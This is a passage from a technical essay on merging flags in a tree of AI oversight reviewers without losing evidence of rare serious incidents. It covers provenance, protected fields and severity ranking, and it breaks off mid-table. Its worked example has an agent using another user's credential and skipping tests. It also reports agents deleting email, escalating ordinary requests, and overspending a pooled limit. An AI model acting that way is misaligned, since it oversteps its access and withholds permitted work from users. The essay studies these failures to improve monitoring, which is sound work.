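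Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so a model may have done some of the reading. The review also skipped groups of only two posts. Given the published group sizes, there are at most 45 such pairs, and if all of them were false merges, the total would rise from 698 incidents to 743.

An error of that size hardly matters for tracking a trend, which was the study's main purpose. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, so another 45 spread over five months would not change the conclusion. Deduplication also prevented a much larger error, since a single incident, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's email, had produced 112 posts. For someone looking for rare and serious cases, however, each false pair could hide one. The researchers reduce this risk by usually choosing the highest-scored post to represent a group.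 A serious incident grouped with a minor one would then be the one shown, but if both were serious, a reader would still miss one of them.

They did not measure how often their method joined or separated posts correctly. The case shows that these errors occur with real reports about AI agents, but it gives no error rate to compare with Pan's.

### Merging in pairs or all at once

When a model writes a new text to cover several reports, the number it reads at a time may matter. In *IOAgent*, Egersdoerfer, Sareen and colleagues (2026) built a system that diagnoses why a scientific program reads and writes files slowly on a supercomputer. A language model writes a separate diagnosis for each aspect of the program's behavior, typically 13 in all. The system merges these diagnoses in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on until one report remains.

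The researchers compared merging in pairs with merging in a single prompt, using an example with four diagnoses. The single prompt dropped the finding that the program jumped around within its files, along with details about the size of the jumps. It also lost a recommendation to use MPI-IO, a library for parallel file access, as well as the references for these points. Merging in pairs kept all of them.

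That is only one example, and it used Llama-3-70B, which is far behind current models. Egersdoerfer and colleagues report that GPT-4o also found it very difficult to merge 13 diagnoses at once, but they give no figures. Newer models can probably combine more reports at once, though this needs testing for any particular tree.

Pairwise merging rewrites each finding more times than a single prompt does. Combining 13 diagnoses takes 12 merges in four layers. If every merge keeps a given finding 98% of the time, about 92% of findings survive all four layers, so pairwise merging is better only if a single prompt would keep fewer than 92%. A single prompt may drop several findings at once, whereas a long series of pairwise merges may gradually strip the detail from one, from "used another user's credential" to "used a different credential" to "retried".

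Rewriting can also attach a true detail to the wrong case. A model that combines the retry flags might write that agents "retried with other users' credentials in 232 sessions", or name the wrong session as the serious one. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studied a related error in the answers AI agents give after looking up several products, bookings or accounts. The agent picks one but describes it with details from another, or with details that the user asked for and the agent never found.

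The rate varied widely between models. In simulated customer service for a telecom company, Qwen3-32B made at least one error of this kind in 54% of its runs, while Gemma-4-31B did so in fewer than 1%. All of Qwen's errors of this kind took a detail from the wrong item, and 17% of its successful runs contained one. Zhu and colleagues did not test the merging of reports, so these rates don't apply to a middle node, but they are a reason to check a merged text for statements that no original supports.

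MEMOIR's merge checks mostly look for missing information. For an optional feature that adds summaries without deleting anything, Anand and colleagues instead prompted a judge to find a fabrication. The judge rejected a summary that had turned a passing mention of a painting into a separate factual claim. A node that rewrites flags needs both kinds of check, because a rewrite can preserve every detail and still attribute one to the wrong agent.

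### Findings that nobody reported

Even a perfect merge can't recover a problem that no reviewer flagged. *TIDE* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents searched simulated office workspaces for problems that nobody had pointed out, such as two versions of a report with conflicting figures. Each of the 30 workspaces had four to six hidden problems among roughly 100 documents, emails and calendar entries. The main score measures how much of the relevant evidence the agents cited for each problem.

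With GPT-5 mini, a single agent scored 47.6%. Ten agents that each read the whole workspace independently scored 32.2%, because they kept reporting the same few obvious problems. When a language model then grouped the findings that described the same problem and kept the best-supported one from each group, the score fell to 28.5%.

Removing duplicates could not have raised this score, since it can't add a problem that all ten agents missed. The fall of almost four points suggests that the step did some damage. It may have merged findings about different problems, or kept a finding that cited fewer of the right documents than the one it discarded. The published scores don't show which explanation is right. Keeping the citations from every duplicate would have guarded against the loss of evidence with little extra work.

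The search worked much better when each round started with the findings from earlier rounds. The score rose to 62.5%, and to 69.1% when the model also had templates describing common kinds of problems. The full method cost 44 cents per workspace, about the same as the ten independent agents. The score reached only 38.0% when the agents were told to look for less obvious problems but weren't shown what the others had found.

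The leaves in the made-up tree read different sessions, so they wouldn't duplicate each other's work as those ten agents did. But if the one leaf that reads the session with the borrowed credential overlooks whose credential it was, the detail is missing before merging begins. A second reviewer might catch it, especially one given the first reviewer's flags and told to look for something else.

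## Which merge rules keep the individual evidence recoverable?

A flag stays recoverable after a merge if the merged record includes its ID and an archive still holds the original text under that ID. A merge that meets both conditions can label a group badly or put the wrong flags in it without destroying evidence. If either condition fails, nobody can get from the record back to the original flag, however good the summary is.

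### What a merged record contains

A merged record needs four parts: the IDs of its members, the values they share, the values on which they differ, and a summary that cites members. Suppose that 190 of the 231 ordinary retries in the made-up case failed and 41 succeeded. The top node's record of them could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Members | 231 flag IDs |
| Shared values | Action: retried after a permission error; authorization: the agent's own credential; severity: low |
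| Differing values | Outcome: failed (190 IDs), succeeded (41 IDs) |
| Summary | "Agents retried with their own credentials in 231 sessions. Of these retries, 41 succeeded." Each sentence links to the flags behind it. |

A node can build such a record in seven steps:

1. Archive every incoming flag unchanged under a permanent ID. A later correction becomes a new version, and the old one stays.
2. Split any flag that reports several things into claims, and link each claim to its parent flag.
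3. Compare the protected fields, such as actor, target and authorization. Never merge claims that differ on one of these or leave it blank.
4. Merge the remaining claims that call for the same response. If a match is doubtful, keep the claims apart and link them as possible duplicates.
5. To merge, take the union of the member IDs, then work out the shared and differing values from the members.
6. Write the summary, cite members sentence by sentence, and check the text for lost and invented details, as MEMOIR's judges do.
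7. Log the decision and the reason for it, and send the record upward.

Archiving comes first so that the node can recover from a mistake in any later step. Pan's simulation kept no such archive, so Pan could not check most of its merges afterwards.

*DeepEvidence* (2026) gives a biomedical research agent several of the same rules. The agent must only add to its graph of findings, keep both results under a shared conflict label when two conflict, and attach a source to every entry. It can also add at most ten new entities per merge cycle, so an eleventh has to wait or go unrecorded.

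### Why set union suits a tree

Step 5 combines records by set union, which puts every ID from either record into the new one and lists each ID once. For any sets of IDs A, B and C,

$$A\cup B=B\cup A,\qquad (A\cup B)\cup C=A\cup(B\cup C),\qquad A\cup A=A$$

These equations mean that union is commutative, associative and idempotent, in that order. Because union is commutative, the middle nodes can report in any order. Because it is associative, an organization could replace its ten middle nodes with five, or add another layer, and the top node would still have the same 240 IDs. Because it is idempotent, a report can arrive twice without changing the result. Adding up counts is not idempotent, so if a middle node sends its 23 retries twice, a running total rises by 46.

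Distributed databases use the same algebra. *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) examines data that many computers copy and change without waiting for one another. One example is the grow-only set, which lets computers add items but never remove them. The copies combine by union, so they will agree once every addition has reached them by some route, even if the network loses, repeats or reorders messages.

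But agreement doesn't guarantee that the evidence survives. A rule that keeps the shorter of two texts, or the alphabetically first if they are equally long, is also commutative, associative and idempotent, because the final result is always the shortest text. If one flag reads "retried after denial" and another reads "retried with another user's credential", no tree that uses this rule can end up with the longer text. In a similar example from Shapiro and colleagues, one computer sets a number to 1, another sets it to 4, and a rule that keeps the maximum changes every copy to 4, leaving no record of the 1.

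Union has one more property that the shortest-text rule lacks, and recoverability depends on it. Everything in either input is also in the result:

$$A\subseteq A\cup B \quad\text{and}\quad B\subseteq A\cup B$$

Written summaries have none of these properties, since a model may word them differently each time. Merging neural networks poses a similar problem. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (2026) covers 26 merging methods, none of which was commutative, associative and idempotent when applied directly. It proposes collecting the original contributions by union and computing the merged network from the whole collection. A node can likewise write each new summary from its members and never merge two summaries. With 231 members, the model could work from the shared and differing values and open only the originals that stand out.

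Union also doesn't determine which flags are grouped together, which may depend on the order they arrive in. In the earlier chaining example, "its user's credential" scored above 0.9 against both "its own credential" and "another user's credential", but those two scored below 0.9 against each other. Suppose a node merges at 0.9 and compares each new flag only with the first flag in a group. If "its own" arrives first, "its user's" joins it and "another user's" starts a new group, but if "its user's" arrives first, all three end up together.

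*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of order dependence in its protocol for sharing knowledge between AI agents' memories. All the agents eventually agree on whether each claim is active, replaced or overruled, but the links between claims can differ with the order of delivery. An exact merge key avoids this problem because whether two flags match depends only on their own fields.

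### Recording what a finding depends on

A set of IDs shows which flags contributed to a finding but not how they support it. Suppose the tree reports, based on three flags, that an agent used another person's credential. Flag a reports that the agent used a certain token, flag b reports that this token belongs to someone else, and flag c quotes a message in which the agent admits borrowing the credential. Flags a and b together support the finding, and so does flag c alone.

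Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced a notation for this kind of dependence in the results of database queries. A semiring is a set with addition and multiplication that follow most of the usual rules, but without subtraction. Multiplication joins pieces of evidence that are needed together, and addition joins alternatives:

$$a\cdot b+c$$

Setting a flag to 0 in a·b + c shows whether the finding survives if that flag turns out to be wrong. Removing c leaves a·b and removing a leaves c, so the finding stands in either case. Removing both leaves 0, because b shows only who owns the token. The plain list {a, b, c} would look the same if the finding needed all three flags, so a reader couldn't tell whether the finding survives the loss of one.

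Green and colleagues give an example with two rows of a query result that both draw on source rows r and s. The full expressions are 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs, where the 2 means the query can produce the row in two ways from the same evidence. If r proves unreliable, s still supports the first row, but the second has no support left.

The notation also distinguishes the ways that sentences in a summary can depend on the same flags. Any one of the 231 flags is enough to support "At least one agent retried", so its expression is a sum. The expression for "Agents retried in 231 sessions" is a product because the sentence depends on every flag, and withdrawing a single one makes it false.

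With ordinary addition, a repeated flag changes the expression, because c + c = 2c. A tree that may deliver reports twice therefore needs the Boolean version, which treats + as "or" and · as "and", so that c + c = c. But the Boolean version also simplifies c + c·d to c, which drops flag d, so a node should keep the full member list beside the expression.

Alternatives are independent only if they come from separate evidence. In an example from *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), three documents seem to support treating two companies as one, but all three trace back to the same promotional announcement. A node that recorded only the documents, and not their shared origin, would count three alternatives instead of one. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026) reports that six of ten entries in a 2026 data-science competition reused prepared evidence between attempts, and two of those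 six did not track its origin.

Databases can produce these expressions automatically, but in an oversight tree a language model would often have to write them. Choudhary (2026) tested how well a model does this in *Keep Your Receipts*. The model built a graph of claims, merged entities, and summaries from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them from papers that had later been retracted. For each item in the graph, it listed alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient on its own. Choudhary then removed some of the evidence and prompted the model five times to judge whether it would still reach each affected conclusion from what remained.

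In two such tests, the lists for merged entities were right 68% and 85% of the time, but the lists for summaries were right only about a third of the time. Nearly all the summary errors involved keeping a summary that the model could no longer support, largely because each summary had several sentences but only one list. Evidence for a single sentence was therefore enough to keep the whole text. When the model made a separate list for each sentence, the lists were right 100% and 88% of the time. The tests were small, with 6 to 121 scored items each, but the improvement is large enough to justify citing members separately for each sentence.

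A missing citation is weaker evidence that a record is unsupported than a wrong citation is. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that a writer's citations may leave out earlier evidence that supports a valid record, so a node should reread the archive before it drops a sentence that seems to have lost its support.

### Fields that block a merge

A protected field must match across all members of a merged record, however similar their wording is. In the made-up case, the most important protected field is authorization.

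The protocol from Lovén and colleagues keeps claims separate when they differ in a field called scope. In their example, an agent in the EU and an agent in the US each hold the sentence "Customer data must be retained for seven years". The protocol links the two claims as related but keeps both, because they state rules for different jurisdictions. If a claim is a true paraphrase of another within the same scope, the protocol marks it as replaced and links it to the active version, but still keeps its text. It also records every decision and the checks that determined it.

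They also check whether two claims contradict each other before merging them. In a test on 104 pairs, 78 of which should have stayed separate, similarity alone wrongly merged seven. With the contradiction check, only one pair was wrongly merged, but six of the 26 true duplicates stayed unmerged. This check would not protect the credential flag, because one agent using its own credential doesn't contradict another agent using someone else's. All 104 pairs had the same scope, so the test doesn't measure how much the protected field helps.

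Protecting a few well-chosen fields can save a lot of reading. *Shape-Aware Three-Way Merge for RDF Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a tool that merges two edited versions of a database of facts and uses the database's rules to decide what counts as a conflict. It found the same 33 conflicts as the closest alternative but produced only 33 questions about them, compared with 845 from the alternative. It also missed all 93 cases in which the versions differed over aliases, or alternative names for the same thing. An oversight tree would have a similar problem if one leaf recorded an account by username and another by email address. The node would treat them as two actors and miss both the duplicate and any disagreement between the flags.

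The value of a protected field can be too specific or too vague. Suppose the 231 ordinary retries involved 60 different files and databases. If the node protected each target's exact name, the top node would receive at least 60 lines about retries, but if it protected nothing about the target, a retry on a test file could merge with a retry on a payroll database. A sensible compromise is to protect the target's type and list the exact names as differing values. The earlier test of whether the reader would respond in the same way can guide this choice, since a payroll database probably calls for a different response than a test file.

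Blank values need their own group. If five leaves didn't fill in authorization, the top node should get a separate line for retries with unknown authorization. Someone can then check those five sessions instead of all 236. But protected fields don't help if a leaf fills one in wrongly, for example by recording the other user's credential as the agent's own.

### Exceptions, compound flags and doubtful matches

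Values that a node does not protect must still be recoverable, so an exception list records each unusual value with the IDs of the flags that have it. With only a summary such as "outcomes varied", a reader looking for the 41 successful retries would have to open all 231 flags.

A compound flag belongs in several groups. If the leaf that reported the credential had also reported that the agent skipped a test, its flag would link to both the credential record and the skipped-test record. The three records would then have 231, 9 and 1 members, which add up to 241 although there are only 240 flags. Counting each parent ID once across all the records gives the right total.

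When the node is unsure whether two flags are duplicates, it can link them as a "possible duplicate" instead of merging them. The flag about "its user's credential" could be linked this way to both the ordinary retries and the credential flag without joining either group. The node should not follow these links from one flag to the next, because chaining would put all of these flags back in one group. Each link adds a line for the next reader, and a node with many doubtful flags could produce a long list of them.

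### How FuzzingBrain V2 merges duplicates

Security research already uses some of these rules. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects. Its AI agents search a program's code for flaws, then try to crash the program to prove that the flaws are real. Each suspected flaw becomes a record with a function name, flaw type, description, confidence score and list of sources. Each source pairs a fuzzer with a sanitizer, which is a tool that detects a certain class of error while the program runs.

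Different agents often report the same flaw, so a small language model compares each new report with the existing ones by function, type and description. Duplicates are merged into one record that combines their sources and keeps the higher confidence score. On a benchmark of 40 vulnerabilities, this reduced the number of reports by 19%, from 1,277 to 1,030.

Combining the sources also preserves more chances to prove a suspected flaw, because each fuzzer that can reach it tries separately to trigger it. The researchers ran only one combination of fuzzer and sanitizer for each vulnerability, so the benchmark hardly tested this benefit.

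Sheng and colleagues don't say whether the system keeps the description from the report it merges away, and their example record has only one description. If the system discards the other, two different flaws of the same type in the same function could be merged into a record that describes only one. The agents that try to trigger the flaw would then work from that description and might never look for the other flaw. By the standard used here, the sources are recoverable, but the original reports may not be.

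The system found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that merging is safe, because the researchers tested the system without several of its other components but not without the deduplicator. They report a related loss, in which the system triggered a similar, easier-to-reach bug and stopped before it found the intended one.

### Undoing a merge

Even with these rules, a node will sometimes merge the wrong flags, and somebody will have to separate them. *Ask the Curator* (2026) describes a similar correction in HERITRACE, a tool for editing databases of facts about publications. A curator merges two records because they share a DOI, a standard identifier for documents. The merge moves all the information into one record and deletes the other. When the curator discovers that the records describe different works, they restore the version the tool saved before the merge. They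 then remove the DOI from the record that should not have had it, because otherwise the false match would remain.

A grow-only set can't delete anything, so a node that uses one has to undo a merge by adding a correction. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) does this for the shared memory of AI agents. It never changes stored records, combines copies by union, and retracts a claim by adding a record that makes the claim inactive. The result is the same whether the claim or the retraction arrives first.

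A retraction in StateFuse can identify a claim by its exact ID or by its content. In a test of 13 corrections, retracting by content recovered the right value every time, while retracting by ID did so 77% of the time because the exact ID was sometimes unavailable. But a retraction by content also deactivates matching claims that arrive later. In an oversight tree, someone who dismissed one retry flag this way could silence every future flag with the same content, much like Grafana's "silence forever" option. Exact IDs are safer for dismissing flags, even if a few corrections then miss their target.

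A correction also has to reach the layers above. Suppose a middle node discovers that one of its 24 retry flags is really the credential flag and separates it. The top node's line about 232 retries is now wrong, and so is any report based on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle this in an AI agent's memory by following the links from a changed record to those that depend on it. They mark each dependent record as needing verification and keep its original text. A record that only resembles the changed one, with no link to it, keeps its status.

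In a test on 300 questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 without the step that passes changes along the links, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links themselves, so the results don't show how well the method works when a model has to write them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) found that an agent that recorded the reasons for its verdicts was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer checks. That benefit also depends on the agent recording its reasons properly.

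If the top node is a language model, telling it that a flag has moved may not be enough. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that when a retraction arrives mid-conversation, the withdrawn evidence and the model's earlier answer are both still in its context. The model has to ignore that evidence while keeping everything else. It is probably safer to start a new conversation and have the model rewrite the summary from the current members.

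### The made-up tree, layer by layer

In the made-up case, these rules produce few extra lines. Suppose every middle node receives some ordinary retry flags, the eight skipped-test flags go to eight different middle nodes, and the credential flag goes to one. The middle nodes then build ten records about retries, eight about skipped tests and one about the credential:

| Layer | Receives | Merged records built | Member IDs in those records |
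|---|---|---|---|
| Middle nodes | 240 flags | 19 | 240 |
| Top node | 19 records | 3 | 240 |

The archive holds all 240 flags, or 36,000 words at 150 words each, but the person at the top reads only three summaries and their exceptions. To check the credential flag, they follow its ID to the original text, which gives the session and line.

If authorization were not a protected field, the middle nodes would send up 18 records and the top node would show two lines. Keeping the credential flag separate therefore adds one record at the middle layer and one line at the top. The increase would be larger in a tree with many small but distinct problems, since each would need its own line.

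### Do the links grow without limit?

If each layer lists all the original IDs, N flags and L merging layers need N × L entries, so the 240 flags need 480 entries at two layers. These entries take little storage at this scale. Paina and colleagues' 27,737 findings would need 138,685 entries in a tree with five merging layers, or about 2.2 megabytes at 16 bytes per entry. Higher nodes can instead link only to the records below them. In the made-up tree, this would cut the top node's links from 240 to 19, but a reader would need an extra step to reach a flag.

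Storing provenance has been practical in databases too. In the course slides *Principles of scalable data management*, Gatterbauer cites an overhead of about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a system that stored the provenance of its data as a graph.

A language model's context window is a bigger constraint. If each ID took ten tokens, 27,737 IDs would take up about 277,000 tokens and leave less room for the flags. An ordinary program can store and combine the IDs, so the model needs to read only the values, the exceptions and the IDs it cites.

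The node can also send a fingerprint of the list, which is a short, fixed-size code computed from the contents. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes an archive in which one fingerprint covers 240 measurements, and changing any of them would change the fingerprint. The top node could use such a fingerprint to check that nobody had altered or removed a member. But nobody can reconstruct a flag from the fingerprint, so the archive still has to keep the originals.

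Expressions such as a·b + c can grow much faster than lists. If a finding needs ten facts and two flags support each, any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of flags would be enough to support it. Choudhary limits each item to eight alternative sets, which can make a finding look less well supported than it is. An oversight tree with such a limit should mark a finding for review when none of its listed sets remains valid, rather than delete it automatically.

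StateFuse has an optional step that saves space by removing old records and keeping only what the current view needs. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't preserve everything a later analysis might need. If the view contained a false merge, removing the records could make the mistake permanent.

### Stored, reachable and noticed

Another objection is that evidence nobody opens is lost in practice, even if every link works. The rules so far mainly ensure that the archive holds each original flag and that a reader can reach it from the merged record. The objection is right that this isn't enough, because the reader also needs a reason to open the original.

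Volkov and colleagues used 282 questions for which an agent's memory contained conflicting facts. A raw log held every fact but pointed out none of the conflicts, while views that listed the competing values together pointed out all of them. Answer accuracy was 97.5% in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

In a separate simulation with 50 tasks, agents could verify facts before acting. Agents whose memory kept only the latest value succeeded in 60% of tasks and made confident mistakes in the other 40%. Agents that followed a cautious rule succeeded in all 50 tasks with every method that kept the conflicting values, including the raw log. A program can apply such a rule to a whole log, but a person is unlikely to read all 232 flags behind one harmless summary.

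On the 282 questions, the cautious rule left many conflicts unresolved, and accuracy fell from 97.5% to 64.9%. An oversight tree that marked every small difference as an exception would likewise leave its readers with many unresolved items.

Evidence that survives a merge can also be obscured in the final report. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic measurements with a user's own account of a task. When the two conflict, the system keeps both values and marks the conflict. But the final written report doesn't label the source of each statement, so readers may not realize that a statement comes only from the user's account.

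An exception list can help a reader notice a flag even after a false merge. Suppose the leaf wrongly recorded the credential as the agent's own but still rated the severity as high. The flag would pass the authorization check and join the 231 retries, but the record would list one exception, "severity: high", with a link to that flag. The reader could open that original directly instead of searching the 232 at random.

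This works only if the node keeps the individual severity ratings and displays the exception where the reader will see it. If the leaf had also rated the severity as low, all its recorded fields would match those of an ordinary retry. The flag would still be stored and reachable, but someone would have to reread its text or the session to discover what the agent had done.

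## How should merged flags be counted, ranked and shown?

A node that has merged its flags correctly can still make the credential flag easy to miss in its report. If the node sorts by number of sessions, the credential flag comes last, after 231 retries and eight skipped tests. In a longer list, a length limit could remove it.

### Counting events, reviewers and sources

The number on a merged record is ambiguous. "Ten flags" could describe any of these situations:

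| What happened | Events | Reviewers | Logs behind the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers read the same session | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten reviewers read one session each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One reviewer read ten sessions | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One reviewer's flag arrived ten times | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Having ten reviewers read the same session protects the tree against one person's misreading, but if the log is wrong, they will probably all be wrong. If one reviewer reads ten sessions, the logs are unlikely to share a fault, but a reviewer who misunderstands a rule may misapply it ten times. Ten AI leaves with the same model and instructions may also make the same mistakes, which would make them closer to one reviewer than to ten.

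Suppose two reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless sessions. If their mistakes are independent, they will both flag the same harmless session 0.25% of the time. But that figure could be close to 5% if both rely on the same misleading log line, in which case the second flag adds almost no evidence.

A node can compute these counts from the distinct sessions, reviewers and evidence pointers among a record's members. It is harder to notice when different pointers lead back to one origin, like the three documents in the earlier example that all came from one announcement. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 13 ways AI agents that share office work can fail together, calls this false corroboration.

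The catalog also covers evidence that never reaches the final record. In one example, a security reviewer objects to a launch, but the approval describes the decision as unanimous. In another, a summary gives an overall pass rate and mentions no serious problem, so a compliance reviewer doesn't learn that some tests failed or that anything is missing. Ma and colleagues define these risks but ran their experiments on five others, so they don't show how often such omissions happen. A merged record can guard against both by giving the number of reviewers who disagreed and marking any evidence the node could not pass on.

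### Flags written after reading other flags

When reviewers read each other's judgments first, they provide fewer independent judgments than there are reviewers. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of AI agents that had to work out which part of their own system had failed. Each agent voted privately, in one condition after only writing its own assessment and in another after also reading everyone else's.

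One of the systems, TradingAgents, has 12 agents that make trading decisions. The researchers planted a fault in each session, but a data feed in the sessions also reported financial results from the future, which was conspicuous but harmless.

| Model | Correct after independent assessments | Correct after reading the others' | Unanimous votes, independent | Unanimous votes, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
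| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 0% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 4% | 30% |

Many agents still voted for the real culprit, but they also voted for the analyst whose data feed everyone had mentioned, so that analyst got as much support as the culprit. When the agents could also question each other, accuracy was still 17 to 35 points lower than with independent votes. On the two benchmarks without such a distraction, reading the other assessments also made the votes more uniform, but accuracy didn't change significantly.

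The independent votes also show that reviewers with nothing to report should be left out of the count. With GPT-OSS 20B, 55% of the votes named no component and only a third included the culprit, yet the team was right 67% of the time because empty votes didn't count. Likewise, the 99 leaves that never read the session with the borrowed credential should not count against the flag.

Sharing can still help reviewers find new problems, as it did in the simulated office workspaces. If every flag records what its reviewer had already read, the node can still identify independent confirmation by counting only flags whose reviewers hadn't seen the others.

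### Mean and maximum severity

Suppose that the leaves rate severity from 0 to 10, and that the 231 ordinary retries get 1 each and the credential flag gets 9. If the credential flag has its own record, its severity is easy to see. If a false merge has put it with the retries, the choice of statistic determines whether the next reader has any hint of it:

| Statistic shown for the group | Without the credential flag | With it |
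|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 9 |
| Flags rated 7 or higher | 0 | 1 |

The maximum is clearly better than the mean for finding an exception, but it also passes on every false alarm. If each of n leaves independently reports a false severe case with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 100 leaves and p = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a report is 63%. This is manageable in a single report, because the average is one false alarm and a reader can check it by opening one session. False alarms are a bigger problem across many reports. If only one report in 20 contains a real severe case, readers will open about 20 false alarms for each real one, and some will probably stop looking.

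Ranking groups by their highest severity rating also favors large groups. If each flag has a 1% chance of being wrongly rated severe, a harmless group of 231 has a 90% chance of containing at least one such flag, compared with 8% for a harmless group of eight. The node should therefore show how many flags have the top rating, as in "highest severity 9 (1 flag of 232)", and link directly to them.

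It could also have a second reviewer open the session before the report goes up. If that reviewer wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, the chance that at least one false alarm reaches the top would fall from 63% to about 10%. But a second reviewer will sometimes dismiss a real case, so the record should keep both ratings.

The mean and the maximum both fail when the harm lies in the total. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, each of five customer-service agents could give a customer up to $20 without approval, but company policy limited the total to $40 a quarter. In one run, payments of $15, $20, $5, $10 and $15 added up to $65. No payment exceeded an agent's own limit, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had little reason to rate any as severe. The total exceeded the $40 limit in 47 of 60 runs. A record about payments, deleted files or data downloads therefore needs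 a sum as well as a maximum.

### Rarest-first selection

If common flags bury rare ones, one remedy is to put the rarest first. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a related problem. After a group of AI agents discusses a decision, only a short memory of the discussion can reach the final decision maker, and the problem is choosing which facts that memory should keep.

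HiddenBench, an existing benchmark for such decisions, gives the helpful facts to single agents and the misleading ones to every agent, so any rule that favors rare facts will score very well on it. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a memory of only the facts that a single agent held led to the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 6% for a memory of only the facts that every agent held.

The researchers therefore built CrossProfile, a set of 60 decisions in which rarity and usefulness vary independently. Each decision has four agents, three options and 12 facts. Five facts support the best option, three are decoys (true facts that favor a competitor), and four are irrelevant. In a decision about hospital scanners, one decoy is that a competing supplier passed every electrical safety inspection. One supporting fact is that the same supplier took nine days to answer urgent repair calls.

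In a crossed design, the researchers gave each kind of fact either to all four agents or to one agent only. This produced eight arrangements of the same sentences, or 480 tasks in all. The rarest-first rule filled the memory with the facts that the fewest agents had stated, up to about 60% of the length of the full list. In the first two rows below, single agents also hold the irrelevant facts:

| Who holds the facts | Rarest first, Qwen2.5-7B | Random, Qwen2.5-7B | Rarest first, Llama-3.1-8B | Random, Llama-3.1-8B |
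|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts: one agent; decoys: all agents | 96.7% | 53.9% | 97.2% | 62.2% |
| Supporting facts: all agents; decoys: one agent | 22.2% | 76.1% | 18.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of all eight arrangements | 64.0% | 64.5% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

On average, rarest-first selection was no better than choosing facts at random. It did much better than random when the rare facts were the useful ones and much worse when they were the decoys. Results for two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depended on who held the decoys in the same way, though the researchers tested V4-Pro on only half of the decisions.

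Putting relevant facts first did better on average, with 73% for Qwen and 75% for Llama. But decoys are relevant too, so when useful facts were rare and decoys were common, even a perfect relevance filter scored 23 to 31 points below the rarest-first rule.

### Showing how many reviewers reported a finding

Imel and colleagues also found that the decision models gave more weight to a fact when more agents had stated it. Each line in the memory began with tags identifying those agents. To isolate the effect of the tags, the researchers gave the models all 12 facts in the classic arrangement, where only one agent holds each supporting fact and every agent holds the decoys. Accuracy was only 54% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 73% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

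Removing the tags raised accuracy by 14, 13 and 24 points respectively. Shuffling them among the facts, which the researchers tried with Qwen and Llama, raised it by about 13 points for each. The lines stayed in the same order throughout, so the gains must have come from changing the tags. The extra trust had no basis here, because the researchers had given the same fact to every agent. However, when the widely held facts were the useful ones, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points.

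A count on a merged record could have the same effect as these tags. If the model at the top node is shown "94 reviewers" beside the retries and "1 reviewer" beside the credential, it may discount the credential. One precaution is to have the model judge each finding before it is shown the counts, then add them for readers who need to know how common a problem is. The experiments concern decisions between options, so an organization should test this on its own flags.

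Readers may also give too much weight to who made a report. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, AI reviewers investigated a service outage after somebody falsely blamed an outside vendor. The reviewers repeated the false claim in 1.7% of cases when an intern made it and in 20% when a vice president with power over them did. The same evidence was available in both cases, but the reviewers opened less of it when the claim came from the vice president.

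The findings about rarity apply only partly to flags. In a purchase decision, facts compete, and accuracy in CrossProfile depended on the balance of supporting facts and decoys in the memory. The credential flag doesn't have to outweigh the 231 retry flags, because they aren't evidence against it. But rarity is a poor guide to importance in both settings. A flag about an agent giving a temporary folder an odd name might be just as rare as the credential flag. The node should rank flags by severity and urgency, and use rarity only to keep unusual flags from dropping off the list.

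No ranking rule can help if a leaf omits the important detail. When the agents in this study held real discussions, the full transcript led to worse decisions than an empty memory, and agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. Instructing the agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised Llama's accuracy by 31 points but made no detectable difference for Qwen. The same instruction would be easy to try on leaves, so that they describe what they saw before rating it.

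### Minority-signal override

Models can also give a lone warning too much weight. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight language models on 2,400 requests derived from real incident reports in fields such as aviation and emergency management. For each request, the model had to cooperate, refuse or escalate to a higher authority.

Models that decided alone escalated 3.8% of the requests they should have handled themselves. That rate rose to 28.3% when three specialist agents each considered one issue (company policy, hidden harm or the need for oversight) and a final responder combined their recommendations. It was 15.8% when one specialist considered all three issues, so splitting the work among specialists seems to have caused much of the increase.

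In one case, an analyst asked a librarian to find government reports, which is an ordinary part of a librarian's job. Two specialists recommended cooperating, but the final responder escalated the request because of a concern about oversight. Sheshanarayana and Magar call this pattern minority-signal override. Its direction depends on the model, as the shares of lone recommendations that the final responder followed show:

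| Final responder | Lone call to escalate | Lone call to refuse | Lone call to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
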